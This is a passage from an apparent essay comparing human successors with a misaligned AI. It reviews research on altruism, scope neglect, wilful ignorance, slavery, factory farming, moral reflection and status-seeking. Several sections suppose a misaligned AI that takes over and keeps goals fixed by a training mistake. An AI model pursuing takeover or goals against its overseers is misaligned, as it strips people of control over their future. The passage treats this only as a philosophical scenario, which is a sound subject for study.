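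They took 60 societies from a sample that other researchers had designed to represent humanity, and found 3,460 paragraphs about morality in books and articles dating from 1704 to 2009. Two of the authors read every paragraph and marked whether it presented any of the seven behaviours as good or bad. A third reader, who did not know the hypothesis, then rated the 1,426 paragraphs that seemed relevant. After settling their disagreements, they had 962 observations, and the behaviour was considered morally good in 961 of them. The exception came from Chuuk, in Micronesia, where an ethnographer reported that people admired open theft as a show of dominance. Seven other paragraphs recorded that the Chuukese approved of respecting property.

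The figure of 961 out of 962 is slightly weaker evidence than it looks. Readers could count the mere mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" as approval, and it is hard to write about loyalty without seeming to approve of it. The average society also had relevant paragraphs for only 4.4 of the seven behaviours. Still, if many societies despised people who helped their families or returned favours, some writers over those 300 years would probably have recorded it. A 2024 follow-up used software to search the ethnographic archive for moral vocabulary and again found most of the seven in most societies.

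The larger difficulty is that people can approve of cooperation without being concerned for others. In the authors' instructions to their readers, cooperation includes "siding with your group in a dispute", going to war to defend the group and avenging a dead relative. Their entry on property covers not stealing "from your group at least". A people could therefore satisfy all seven rules while looking after one another and raiding their neighbours.

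The authors found much praise for sharing in general, which would be better evidence of concern. They left most of it out because they often could not tell whether people were sharing with relatives, friends or anyone at all. This makes sense for a theory of cooperation, but it excludes much of the evidence that would help settle how far human concern extends.

### Giving money to a stranger

Experiments with real money avoid some of these problems. In the *dictator game*, a researcher gives one person a sum such as $10 and asks how much they would like to give to a stranger. The stranger has no say, and usually neither person learns who the other is. Someone who cared only about money would keep all of it.

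In 2011, Christoph Engel pooled the results of more than a hundred such experiments. On average, people gave away about 28% of the money, and about 36% of people gave nothing. So most people will give something to a stranger who cannot reward or punish them.

Some people seem to give a few dollars mainly to avoid making the most selfish choice available, rather than out of concern for the stranger. In the ordinary game a person can only give or keep, so keeping everything is the most selfish choice. Some researchers have also let the dictator take money from the stranger. The stranger is no less deserving than before, so a person who gives out of concern should still give, but many stop. Engel's analysis showed no significant effect of this change, but FORRT's *Dictator games*, an entry in an online atlas of attempts to reproduce published research, records that Zhang and Ortmann found one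 when they checked his work in 2014. The rest of his results held up.

In a 2006 experiment by Dana, Cain and Dawes, dictators first decided how to divide $10 with another person. The experimenters then offered them $9 to leave, in which case the other person would never hear about the game. Around a third accepted. This is a strange choice for a selfish person, who could have kept $10, or for a kind one, who could have kept $9 and given away the last dollar. It makes sense for someone who does not want to give but would feel bad about disappointing a person who knew they could have given.

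People may also give more when the experimenter can see their choices. In the 1990s Elizabeth Hoffman and colleagues ran a *double-blind* version, using sealed envelopes so that not even the researchers could find out who had given what. Roughly two thirds of the dictators kept everything, but about a third still gave money away. Other experimenters found that hiding people's choices reduced giving by less or not at all, so it is not clear how much of ordinary giving is done to look generous.

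These games therefore support a weaker form of the premise. The average gift of 28% overstates how much people care about the strangers they are paired with, since part of it comes from manners and embarrassment. The remainder also seems to differ between people, since some give nothing once they can do so without shame, while others keep giving in complete secrecy.

### Lost wallets

People in a laboratory know they are being studied. Alain Cohn, Michel Maréchal, David Tannenbaum and Christian Zünd avoided this problem in an experiment published in 2019. Their assistants handed a wallet to someone at the counter of a bank, hotel, post office or similar place, said they had found it in the street and asked the person to deal with it. The wallets were transparent and contained a supposed owner's email address. Some held no money, and others held the local equivalent of about $13.

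According to the technology news site Silicon Canals, researchers handed in 17,303 wallets in 355 cities across 40 countries. Of the people who received a wallet without money, 40% emailed the owner, compared with 51% of those who received one with money. Most people would expect the opposite, since a wallet with cash is more worth keeping, and the academic economists the researchers surveyed also predicted the result wrongly. Shaul Shalvi, who wrote a commentary on the experiment, told Scientific American that the same pattern appeared in 38 of the 40 countries.

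There are two natural explanations. Recipients may have cared more about an owner who stood to lose more, or they may have disliked thinking of themselves as thieves, and keeping an empty wallet feels less like theft. The team tested the first explanation by varying whether the wallet contained a key, which is valuable to its owner but useless to anyone else. PBS's *Humans are surprisingly honest when it comes to returning lost wallets* reports that recipients sent more emails when there was a key. This is fairly direct evidence of concern for a stranger, because the key changed only how much the stranger would lose.

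Concern for others may not explain most of the result. Cohn emphasised the other motive in a statement from the University of Zurich, saying that people care more about seeing themselves as honest than about a short-term gain. This kind of honesty is valuable in a neighbour but would be worth less in a successor, because a ruler can refrain from stealing and still have no wish to help anybody.

The experiment also measured behavior in a rather specific situation. The recipients were at work, where their employer might have rules about lost property, and the wallet contained a shopping list in the local language, so the owner was presumably a compatriot. Writing an email takes only a few minutes. But people who didn't send one weren't necessarily dishonest. When Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment in China, in a study published in 2023, they went back for the wallets and recovered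 many that nobody had emailed them about.

### Helping to end someone else's pain

The psychologist Daniel Batson spent much of his career studying whether people who feel empathy for someone in distress help in order to relieve that person's suffering or their own discomfort at watching it.

His best-known experiment, from 1981, separates the two by varying how easily people can leave. Students watched a young woman called Elaine receive what they believed were electric shocks. When she found them very hard to bear, the experimenter asked whether the student would take her place. Some students knew that if they refused, they would have to watch all of the remaining shocks, while others knew that they could go home after seeing the first two. A student who only wants to stop feeling upset should go home if allowed to, but one who wants Elaine to stop suffering has a reason to stay, because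 leaving won't end the shocks.

Batson also varied how much empathy the students felt by showing them a questionnaire in which Elaine's interests and values were either much like theirs or very different. When Elaine was different, most students helped if they would otherwise have to watch, but few did if they could leave. When she was similar, nearly all helped in both cases.

One would expect this if empathy leads people to care about the other person's welfare for its own sake. Batson and his students then tested other selfish explanations, such as wanting to avoid guilt or feel pleased with oneself, and argued that none fitted the results. Robert Cialdini and colleagues disagreed, and proposed that people who empathise with someone come to feel that they and the other person are partly one, so that by helping her they are in a sense helping themselves.

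For a comparison of successors, this dispute may matter less than it does in psychology. If a ruler feels at one with the people he governs and therefore wants them to flourish, they will probably flourish, whatever the right name for his motive. What should worry Anna is the way in which Batson produced the empathy. He did it by telling students that Elaine resembled them. The same experiment that gives some of the best evidence for real concern also suggests that people feel it much less readily for someone unlike themselves. (The groups were small, too, with only about a dozen students in each.)

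### Friends, strangers and rivals

Earlier ratings of loyalty in the ethnographic record, which Curry and colleagues review, support this suspicion. Loyalty to the local community was at least moderate in 77 of 83 cultures (93%), loyalty to the wider society in 60 of 84 (71%), and loyalty to the ethnic group in 45 of 86 (52%). Different researchers used different scales, so the percentages are not strictly comparable, but they are consistent with the idea that attachment weakens as the group grows.

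In 2014, Daniel Balliet, Junhui Wu and Carsten De Dreu combined the results of experiments in which people could give something up to benefit a member of their own group or of another group. In some experiments the groups were real, such as nationalities, and in others the researchers had created them for the experiment. They found that people cooperated more with their own group, by about a third of a standard deviation, which psychologists regard as a small to medium difference. If cooperation follows a bell curve, a typical person dealing with their own group is more cooperative than about 63% of people dealing with outsiders.

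So the two distributions overlap a great deal, and people are not indifferent to those outside their group. In the analysis, the difference came from extra generosity towards insiders, while people treated members of the other group about as well as they treated strangers whose group they did not know. If Anna is merely an outsider to the people in control, she can therefore expect roughly the modest decency that strangers show one another in these experiments.

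In competition, empathy can disappear and even reverse, so that people enjoy a rival's bad luck. Mina Cikara and colleagues scanned the brains of devoted Boston Red Sox and New York Yankees fans while they watched simulated baseball plays. The fans reported pleasure when the rival team failed, even against a third team, when their own side had nothing to gain. Those with the strongest response in a brain region associated with reward also said they were more likely to insult, threaten or hit a supporter of the other team. Sport is a mild rivalry and few fans took part, so one should not read too much into the scans, but most people will recognise the pleasure of seeing a rival fail.

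### How much concern the premise needs

This evidence supports a modest version of the premise. Behaviour that looks like concern for others is common. Nearly two thirds of people give something in dictator games, and about half of those who received a wallet with money in it wrote to the owner. The concern is at least partly real, since people help when they could leave and sometimes give when nobody will know, but it is weak toward distant people. The studies do not establish that most people care a great deal about strangers, let alone about everyone equally.

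Whether weak concern is enough depends on how it adds up. Suppose that a ruler divides all resources between himself and n strangers, and that each doubling of a person's resources improves that person's life by the same amount. The ruler counts an improvement in a stranger's life as worth w times the same improvement in his own. The division he likes best gives the strangers a share of

nw / (1 + nw).

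The average gift in the dictator game, 28%, corresponds to a w of about 0.39 when there is one stranger. This is probably too high, because much of the giving comes from embarrassment. But if w is only 0.001, a ruler would give away 0.1% if there were one stranger and 99.9% if there were a million, because his small concern for each of them adds up.

Real people may not add up their sympathy for others in this way. Studies of charitable giving have repeatedly found that donors will pay hardly any more to help thousands of victims than to help a few. If a ruler has a fixed amount of sympathy for strangers as a whole, their combined share does not rise with their number. A w of 0.001 spread over all of them would leave them with a tenth of one per cent between them. If he regards some of them as rivals, w is negative for those people, and he will give something up to make their lives worse.

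## Whether human cruelty and neglect come from error or from values

A ruler whose sympathy does not grow with the number of strangers may simply be making a mistake. He may care a little about each of them but fail to add up that concern. Under the third premise, a similar defence applies to people in general. Their values are better than their record suggests, because bias, ignorance or incentives often keep them from acting on concern they do have.

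This defence could cover any cruelty, because someone could always describe the cruelty as a failure to appreciate something, even if only how much it hurts. The defence is worth little without a test by which some conduct would count as coming from values rather than error.

### A test for error

Cruelty or neglect comes from error if the person would endorse acting differently after learning the relevant facts and seeing where his conduct conflicts with other things he believes or wants. If he would understand all of this and carry on, it comes from his values. For example, a man who kicks a dog in the dark because he mistakes it for a sack would be horrified when someone turned on the light, but a man who kicks it because he enjoys the yelp would not.

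Endorsing a change is easier than making it. Many smokers, for example, want to quit but keep smoking. This gap matters less for a human successor, because a ruler with capable machines only has to order the change.

A more serious difficulty is that people can resolve an inconsistency in either direction. A woman who gives generously to one sick child and ignores a thousand others could become consistent by helping the thousand, or by ignoring the first child too. The argument from shared values works only if she would help the thousand.

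### Large numbers and single victims

The ruler who fails to multiply shows *scope neglect*, a failure to value a benefit more when it reaches more beings. *Beyond ordinal scales* recounts a study from the early 1990s in which William Desvousges and colleagues asked people how much they would pay to prevent the deaths of migratory waterfowl. People offered very similar amounts to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds.

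Economists dispute how general this is. Critics of such surveys had claimed that few tests compared the answers of separate groups, and Richard Carson replied in *Contingent Valuation Surveys* that there were more than 30 of these tests. *Internal and external scope in willingness-to-pay estimates for threatened and endangered wildlife* (1999) reported a test with endangered species. Separate groups passed by offering more money for a larger set of species than for a smaller one, but people who valued both sets failed. This is surprising because people might be expected to correct themselves when they see the two quantities together.

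For human lives, the amount people will spend usually rises with the number at risk but soon levels off. *Diminished neural responses for greater numbers of lives at risk* (2026) reports an experiment in which 25 people in Britain had an imaginary £100,000 to spend on saving lives. On average they spent £13,175 to save one compatriot, £2,972 per life to save five, and £721 per life to save thirty-two. Total spending therefore rose by 75%, from about £13,000 to about £23,000, for thirty-two times as many lives.

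Part of this may be reasonable, since a household that gives £50 to save ten swans cannot give £500,000 to save 100,000, and many people answer such questions by thinking about their fair share. A ruler who controlled the resources of a galaxy would not have such a tight budget. But the volunteers with the imaginary money rarely came near its limit when only a few lives were at stake, so tight budgets do not explain everything.

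People who see an inconsistency in their concern for others may correct it by caring less. In the *identifiable victim effect*, a related bias that seems to fit the error account even better, people give more to one named child with a photograph than to victims they know only as a statistic. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) found in *Sympathy and callousness* that people taught about this discrepancy gave less to the named victim and no more to the others, so total giving fell.

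This finding would seriously weaken the error account if it were secure, but *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect* (Maier, Wong and Feldman, 2024) repeated the research and found no sign of the effect. According to FORRT's record of the replication, the upper end of the estimate was that the kind of victim accounted for about 0.3% of the variation in giving. If people's giving hardly differed between kinds of victim, their response to Small and colleagues' lesson about that discrepancy is a poor guide to how people correct real discrepancies.

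Compassion may also depend on how victims are described. Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues (2014), in *Compassion Fade*, found that compassion can start to decline with the second person in need, but that it recovered when they described several people as a single unit. A preference that changes with the description of the same people looks more like a flaw in attention than a settled value. But the research on victim numbers doesn't show what people would settle on once they noticed this inconsistency. Some might increase their concern to match the number of victims, and others might decide that they had never cared very much.

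### Excuses

The psychologist Albert Bandura studied how people with ordinary moral standards stop applying them, a process he called *moral disengagement*. They use mild words for what they are doing, say somebody else gave the order, blame the victims, or think of them as less than human.

In 1975 Bandura, Bill Underwood and Michael Fromson had students punish groups of supposed decision-makers for poor decisions by choosing an electric shock from 1 to 10 in strength, though nobody really received the shocks. Some students first overheard an assistant describe the group as decent and perceptive, and others heard him describe its members as animals. The students chose stronger shocks for groups described as animals, and also when they shared responsibility with others rather than each answering for his own choice.

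A false belief about the victims caused some of the harm here, and the truth might have corrected that belief. But people often have a motive for holding such beliefs. James Konow showed this in an experiment that Spiekermann (2013) describes in *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room*. Pairs of people each stuffed ten envelopes. Konow credited one member of each pair with 55 to 75 cents an envelope and the other with 25 to 45 cents, and told both that the difference was arbitrary. The better-paid person then divided the joint earnings and kept 59% on average.

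Konow next asked the same people to divide money between two strangers who had worked for the same unequal rates. They had nothing to gain this time, yet on average they still gave more to the stranger with the higher rate. People who had never divided any money for themselves split it equally. Among those whose choices fitted the theory's assumptions, 39% showed the bias. It seems that they had talked themselves into a rule of fairness that had just paid them. (As Spiekermann notes, they might instead have identified with the stranger who resembled them.)

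These people already knew that the rates were arbitrary, so repeating the facts would have achieved nothing. Arguing with them might have worked, perhaps by asking which rule they would have chosen before they knew their own rate. Spiekermann adds that such beliefs are easier to keep when all of a person's peers share them. For example, a slave owner rarely hears such an argument if his neighbours, newspapers and clergy all agree with him.

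### Choosing not to know

Some people avoid the facts. In 2007 Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang asked people to choose between two ways of dividing money with a stranger. Option A gave the chooser $6 and the stranger $1, while option B gave each $5. When people could see all the amounts, 74% chose B.

In another version, the chooser saw only his own payment. The stranger's payments were equally likely to be the ones above or the same two swapped, and if they were swapped, A was better for both people. The chooser could find out which for free by clicking a button. Spiekermann reports that 44% did not click, and that 86% of those who didn't chose A. Among those who clicked and learned that A would hurt the stranger, 25% chose it.

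*Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Larson and Capra, 2009) confirmed the result in a double-blind experiment. *Ignorance by Choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) pooled the decisions of 6,531 people in similar experiments. About 40% avoided the information, and generous choices were 15.6 percentage points less common than among people who received it.

Whether these people are making a mistake depends on whether the test gives them the facts or leaves them to look for them. The simple test suggests that they are, because most people choose fairly when they have the facts. But these people could have had the facts for free and preferred not to, even though they might have behaved well if someone had forced them to look. One can call their ignorance an error, but their avoidance of the facts a choice.

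Not everyone who stays ignorant is looking for an excuse. In *Evidence for multiple motivational accounts of willful ignorance in prosocial decision making* (tho Pesch, Baumert and Fiedler, 2026), 878 people made several such choices over about ten days. When their own money was at stake, 22.5% left a charity's payment hidden. When they were dividing money between two charities and could not gain by staying ignorant, 20.4% still did not look. Even when knowing the facts would have made the right answer obvious, 13.5% did not look.

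Of those who stayed ignorant with their own money at stake, a third did so in every situation, which suggests that they were not paying attention. Another 19% also avoided the facts when choosing between charities but looked when there was no conflict, perhaps because they disliked hard choices. Only about 21% fully fitted the self-serving pattern, in which people avoid the facts only when their own money is at stake and choose selfishly only when they can stay ignorant. A further group avoided the facts but were just as selfish when they had them. These shares are rough, because tho Pesch and colleagues inferred the motives from behaviour, but they are consistent with a good deal of honest inattention.

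The test for a successor should therefore also cover whether he would seek out the facts without anyone making him. The participants in these experiments could expect that other people might confront them one day, but a ruler without rivals could make sure that nobody did.

### Factory farming

There were no factory farms in 1900. Forethought puts the number of land animals now slaughtered in them at over 70 billion a year, including about 200 million chickens a day. If these animals suffer as they seem to, factory farming is the largest present-day test of the view that human cruelty and neglect come from error.

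Some of the harm looks like error, since few shoppers have seen the inside of a chicken shed. However, Pesch and colleagues mention earlier research on people who care about animal welfare but ignore information about how farmers produce meat. Scope neglect probably contributes too, because people do not feel a thousand times worse about the suffering of a billion hens than about the suffering of a million.

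Incentives explain more of the cruelty and neglect. A farmer who gives his hens more room has higher costs than his competitors, and a shopper who pays extra for one box of eggs changes almost nothing. In 2018 nearly 63% of California's voters approved a law against selling eggs, pork and veal from animals kept in the tightest confinement. Many of these voters must have bought such products the week before. They were willing to pay more if everybody else had to, which is the sort of change the test requires.

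But the standard they voted for is modest, since it can leave a hen with as little as a square foot of floor. And many people who have watched the footage and do not doubt that pigs suffer still want bacon at its present price. They aren't missing any facts, and they may care a little about pigs but more about bacon.

Even a small concern for animals could matter a great deal in the long run. If somebody invents bacon that tastes the same, costs the same and harms no pig, people who care even slightly have a reason to switch. Factory farming is therefore better evidence of what people will give up for animals than of how they would treat them if kindness required almost no sacrifice. The more worrying cases, when considering human successors, are those where the cruelty itself, or a tradition that includes it, is part of what people want.

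### Slavery and genocide

The campaign against the British slave trade is some of the best historical evidence for the view that cruelty and neglect come from error. Most people in Britain had never seen a slave ship. In 1788 campaigners published a diagram of one, the *Brookes*, showing people packed in rows on its decks. Within a few years perhaps 300,000 people had given up slave-grown sugar, a small sacrifice they made after learning the facts.

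Slave owners knew the facts about slavery because they lived among the people they owned and saw the whippings. Most of them still resisted abolition. When Parliament ended slavery in most of the British Empire in 1833, it set aside £20 million to compensate the owners and nothing for the people they had enslaved.

Many owners also believed that black people were inferior, but Thomas Jefferson's case suggests that slavery did not always depend on this belief. Although he suspected that black people were less intelligent, he wrote in 1809 that their degree of talent was no measure of their rights. He called slavery a moral evil, and in 1820 he described the dilemma as one of justice on one side of the scale and self-preservation on the other. He owned more than 600 people over his lifetime and freed very few of them, even though he recognized the inconsistency.

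Loyalty to the group can also lead people to take part in genocide. In July 1942 the commander of a German police battalion ordered his men to shoot the Jews of Józefów, a Polish village, and offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel up to it. According to the historian Christopher Browning, about a dozen of some 500 men accepted at that point, though more found ways to avoid shooting once it had begun. The battalion killed about 1,500 people. Browning thinks many of the men took part because refusing would have left an ugly job to their comrades. Daniel Goldhagen, who studied the same battalion, gives much more weight to their hatred of Jews.

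On Goldhagen's reading, the men killed in large part because they held false beliefs about Jews, and one can at least imagine the truth dispelling those beliefs. On Browning's reading, many of the men felt some revulsion and shot anyway. They could see that their victims were unarmed and that many were women and children, but they cared more about what their comrades would think.

In both slavery and genocide, false belief, loyalty and self-interest supported one another, so it is misleading to ask for a single cause. Suppose an owner would free his slaves if he lost either his racial beliefs or his profits. Then correcting his beliefs is enough, and the error account is right about him. But if profit alone would lead him to keep his slaves, as it seems to have done for Jefferson, then correcting his beliefs would make him feel guilty but he would still keep them.

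This balance would change in the long run, because a successor with machines to do the work would have no economic need for slaves, and one of the strongest motives for slavery would fade. Loyalty and hatred do not depend on a shortage of labour in the same way, and wealth would make them easier to act on.

### The widening of moral concern

A *moral circle* is the set of beings whose interests a person or society takes into account, and many people believe it has been growing for centuries. In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), the philosopher Peter Singer credited reason with part of the growth. He argued that once people have to justify their conduct to others in their tribe, they start to give impersonal reasons, and it is hard to explain why such reasons should apply only within the tribe.

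Forethought's essay *Convergence and Compromise* accepts that attitudes to slavery, civil rights and women have improved, and that even most dictatorships now pretend to be democracies, but it gives several reasons to doubt that this trend will continue. People who grew up with modern values will naturally see history as progress towards them. The liberal trend may be an accident of which countries industrialised first and won the major wars. Or liberal values may have spread because they help modern economies grow, in which case the trend could end when human labour loses its value.

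Pressure also explains some of the change. Many countries gave up slavery because Britain pushed them to. The Mormon church had treated polygamy as sacred, but in 1890, under heavy pressure from the US government, its president announced a revelation against it. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. Their disapproval may be sincere, but it began with federal law rather than reflection, and under a different government they might have sincerely believed something else.

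The victims themselves applied much of the pressure for moral progress. Workers went on strike, women campaigned for the vote, and enslaved people rebelled. Chickens cannot do any of these things, and if moral progress depends on protest by those it excludes, it may not reach beings who cannot protest. Forethought raises the same worry about digital minds designed never to complain, even when they are serving someone in a way that is bad for them.

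Factory farming is the clearest counterexample to the idea that human moral concern steadily expands. It grew to its present size in the same century that many countries gave women the vote and outlawed racial discrimination. More people than ever may now say that animals matter, even though humans treat far more animals badly than they used to.

An improvement in conduct is therefore weak evidence of what reflection does, unless one can separate the effect of argument from the effects of power and profit. The British families who gave up sugar may still have been sincere.

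### Where reflection leads

Forethought examines whether people with power would come to agree on what makes the future good. Its demanding standard requires the agreement to be widespread and accurate, and people to be motivated to act on it. Conditions would also have to be reasonably favourable. Humanity must survive and choose its future instead of leaving it to competition. People must avoid false beliefs that spread faster than true ones, and no early decision can have closed off the best options before anyone has thought about them.

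There is some reason for optimism, because many moral disputes are really disputes about facts. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they predict different consequences. Advanced AI advisers could settle many of these factual questions and point out errors of reasoning that people would recognise at once.

But Forethought doubts that people will take the advice. Politicians already choose advisers who share their outlook, and ask them how to act on it rather than whether it is wrong. A man buying his partner a birthday present might suspect that he would give the money to strangers after a thousand years of moral reflection, and still buy the present. And an argument that would persuade someone after a million years of thought may not persuade him now, which Forethought compares to explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest.

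Even people who do reflect may end up with very different values. They now agree on goods like health and wealth partly because these help with almost any aim, and partly because they have done very little reflecting so far. Their present agreement therefore gives little reason to expect that they would still agree after much more reflection.

Suppose, as a rough model, that reflection is a random walk in which each step moves a person's or an AI's values one unit in a random direction. Two humans start at the same point, and an AI starts 100 units away. After n steps each, the typical (root-mean-square) distance between the humans is √(2n), and the distance between a human and the AI is √(100² + 2n).

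| Steps of reflection | Between two humans | Between a human and the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 100 | 14 | 101 |
| 10,000 | 141 | 173 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,414 | 1,418 |

After a million steps, humans' initial closeness to one another makes almost no difference. If reflection worked this way, more of it would weaken the argument from shared values.

People probably reflect less aimlessly than this, because they test new ideas against convictions they already hold. Someone might change her mind repeatedly about art, God and the best form of government without ever wondering whether to torture children. If concern for others is one of the convictions that lasts, two people can come to disagree about a great deal and each still leave a future that the other finds worth having.

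Forethought also sets a higher standard than the argument from shared values requires. It asks whether people would agree closely enough to reach nearly the best possible future, which even small disagreements could prevent. Anna only needs human successors, after reflection, to do better by her standards than a misaligned AI would. That could be true even if Forethought is right to be pessimistic about agreement.

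### Holding the AI to the same standard

A fair comparison between humans and a misaligned AI uses either the present values of both or the values both would hold after reflection. If defenders of humans set aside factory farming and slavery because humans would reject them on reflection, they cannot then judge the AI by the goals it has on the day it takes over. The AI could also reflect, and might find that its goals rested on false beliefs or conflicted with one another. It could probably study more moral philosophy than any human has, and do so much faster.

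How reflection would affect an AI depends on whether good arguments can motivate any mind that understands them. Some philosophers think that anyone who sees that something is wrong thereby has some motive against it. If they are right, and if there are moral truths to find, a misaligned AI that thought about morality might reason its way to concern for others, perhaps sooner than humans would. Its greater intelligence would then count in its favour, and there might be little reason to prefer human successors.

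David Hume held the opposite view, that reason tells us how to get what we want but cannot by itself make us want anything new. If he is right, facts and arguments can change what someone does only by appealing to something he already cares about. A farmer who learns that pigs feel pain has a reason to change because he already dislikes causing pain. An AI that wants only paperclips may know more than he does about pigs' nervous systems, but that knowledge gives it no reason to help them. Appeals to consistency have the same limit, since asking how a pig differs from a dog can give a man who loves his dog a reason to care about pigs, but not an AI that cares about neither animal.

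This is the best reason to treat the two cases differently. Most humans already have some concern for others, which new facts can extend to new beings, and a misaligned AI may have none. The difference then comes entirely from that initial concern, and the third premise adds nothing for a mind without it, human or artificial. But if training left an AI with even a slight dislike of suffering, reflection might enlarge it just as it might enlarge the farmer's.

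Other supposed differences between humans and a misaligned AI do not hold up. An AI would presumably approve of the values it reached by reflection, just as humans would approve of theirs. Humans have improved their conduct partly because their victims fought back, and an AI might also behave better under pressure. Reflection would not necessarily correct a misaligned AI's goals just because they came from a mistake in training. Its makers made that mistake, and the AI need not see it as a reason to change its goals. Similarly, people do not stop loving their children when they learn that natural selection favoured parental love because it spread genes.

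Anna also can't assume that reflection only adds concern. Suppose a human ruler spends a century studying where his feelings come from. He concludes that his mild sympathy for strangers is left over from life in small bands, when almost anyone a person met might later return a favour. He finds that it conflicts with his other aims, and he asks his doctors to remove it. He knows all the facts, has seen the inconsistency and endorses the change, so by the test his earlier sympathy was the error.

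## Selfishness, spite and status as parts of ordinary human values

After his doctors remove his sympathy, the ruler may keep his taste for comfort, his pride and his grudges. These are ordinary human wants and need not rest on any mistake. The third premise holds that correcting errors would strengthen people's concern for others. A pessimist can accept this and reply that people would still want everything else they want now, and that concern for others has never been most of what they want.

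### What people do with wealth

In a 2023 essay that separates AI alignment from moral achievement, Matthew Barnett predicts that if people learn to align AI, they will use it mostly to raise their own consumption. Because aligned AI would in effect make its owners much richer, Barnett looks at how people already spend money. In 2019 a typical American household devoted 3.1% of its spending to gifts and charity, and most of the rest to things like housing and vehicles for its own members. People today are many times richer than their ancestors, and they still care mainly about themselves, their families and their friends.

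Barnett doesn't expect AIs to make up for human selfishness. He expects customers to choose AIs that serve them rather than humanity as a whole, just as employers choose workers who serve the firm. An aligned AI may well obey the law and respect common moral norms, but so do most selfish people, and those norms permit eating meat.

Barnett does not think that selfishness is always bad. If everyone is rich, it makes little difference whether they spend their money on themselves or on each other. Selfishness is a danger to beings with no money of their own, such as animals and perhaps AIs. He thinks it at least somewhat likely that AIs able to suffer would be more productive or cheaper to train than AIs that are not. Their owners would then have to give up output or money to spare them suffering, and he expects most owners to refuse.

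His figure makes a large difference to Carol, the impartial judge who values a unit of general welfare at 1 and a unit of a ruler's private comfort at 0.2. If a ruler spends 3% on general welfare and the rest on comfort, his overlap for her is

0.97 × 0.2 + 0.03 × 1 = 0.224.

Nearly all of this comes from his own pleasures. If Carol thinks those are worth nothing, he scores 0.03, less than the 0.05 scored by the imaginary AI that kept a trace of its training. So a ruler who spent like a typical household would be better than that AI only if his luxuries had some value.

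The 3.1% probably understates people's concern for others, because taxpayers also fund schools and hospitals for strangers, though they expect to use some of these themselves. It also reflects what people give while they have expenses such as mortgages.

### Whether abundance would make people generous

The usual reply to Barnett is that people's private wants are limited. A person can live in only so many houses, so someone who owned a galaxy would soon have nothing left to buy for herself. If she cared about strangers even slightly, she might as well spend the rest on them.

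A simple model shows how large this effect could be. Suppose a person gets ln(c) from spending c on herself and a × g from giving g to others. She should spend on herself until another unit would do as much for her as giving it away, which happens when

1/c = a, or c = 1/a.

If a unit is a comfortable yearly income and a is 1/1,000, she keeps the first 1,000 units and gives away everything beyond that. With one unit, she gives nothing. With 10,000, she gives away 90%. With a billion, she gives away all but a millionth. So she can give nothing today and almost everything once she is much richer, without any change in her values.

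Barnett doubts that selfish wants run out in this way. He points out that people do not seem to give a much larger share of their income to charity as they become richer. This fits the model if most people are not yet rich enough to start giving, but that is harder to say of billionaires. Most of them have not made a pledge like Warren Buffett's, to give more than 99% of his fortune to philanthropy.

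The reply can also work if most people never become generous. Suppose Ben wants only a good life near home, while Carol wants to fill a distant galaxy with flourishing people. Ben has little use for a galaxy he will never visit, so Carol can offer him something he would enjoy more in exchange for his claim to it. If 95 people in 100 are like Ben and five are like Carol, the five could end up deciding how to use nearly all distant resources.

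This requires property rights and trade. If Ben ruled alone, he might leave the galaxy empty. If future settlers go into space for a return on their investment, as Barnett expects, Ben would hold out for a high price. Altruists might also have to compete with other buyers, such as missionaries who want a galaxy for their faith or a vain man who wants one for a monument to himself.

### Competition for rank

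Unlike the wish for comfort, the wish to outrank other people can't be satisfied for everyone, because they can't all come first. If Ben and his neighbour each want to own more than the other, neither will sell a galaxy while the other keeps his. The 95 then keep their shares, and the five people like Carol decide how 5% of distant resources are used, instead of nearly all of them.

Many people seem to care about rank for its own sake. In 1998 Sara Solnick and David Hemenway published a survey of students and staff at the Harvard School of Public Health. They asked whether people would rather earn $50,000 where others earned $25,000, or $100,000 where others earned $200,000, with the same prices in both places. About half chose the lower income. Far fewer chose a shorter holiday in order to have more time off than others, so people care about rank more in some things than in others. The income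 question was hypothetical, and some respondents may have doubted that prices would be the same.

*Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status* points out that people seek prestige even on internet forums where they never see each other's faces. This suggests that they want something fairly abstract and will seek it in whatever setting they are in. The researcher David Althaus thinks that contests in which one person's gain is another's loss could become more common as scarcity declines.

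But such contests need not use many resources. Chess players compete over a rating, which takes almost no resources to produce. In the 1940s, the anthropologist William Bascom found that men on the Micronesian island of Pohnpei won prestige by bringing enormous yams to feasts. The resources a status contest uses depend on what people admire, and a society that found it vulgar to own galaxies would leave plenty for Carol. Some competitors may also care a little about strangers. As they acquired more galaxies, they would at some point notice that another one could help strangers far more than it could raise their own rank.

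So the abundance reply holds if people compete over things that use few resources, but not if they admire sheer size. Even in the worst case, a galaxy full of trophies is worth about as much to Carol as a galaxy full of paperclips. Selfishness and vanity can lower the value of a human future towards zero, but they do not make it negative unless somebody suffers to satisfy them.

### Harming people who have done nothing wrong

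Economists have found that some people will pay to make others worse off. Herrmann, Thoni and Gachter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, report an experiment with 1,120 university students in 16 cities. Students played anonymously in groups of four. Each received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a common project, which paid every member 0.4 tokens for each token put in. Each student finished with 20 tokens if everyone kept theirs, and with 0.4 × 80 = 32 if everyone contributed everything. But a student always did best by keeping all her own tokens, since she still received a share of what the project paid from the others' contributions.

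In one version, students could punish each other after seeing how much each had contributed. A student could spend one token to remove three from another student. The same four students played ten rounds together and never learned who had punished them.

In every city, as one would expect, students punished those who had contributed less than they had. But some also punished people who had contributed as much as they had, or more, which Herrmann and colleagues call *antisocial punishment*. It was rare in Boston and Melbourne, but in some other cities students punished generous members about as harshly as selfish ones. The table gives average contributions, out of 20, for three of the cities with the least antisocial punishment and three of those with the most.

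| City | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Nottingham | 6.9 | 15.0 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |

Where students mostly punished the selfish, the threat of punishment roughly doubled or tripled contributions. Where they also punished the generous, it achieved nothing.

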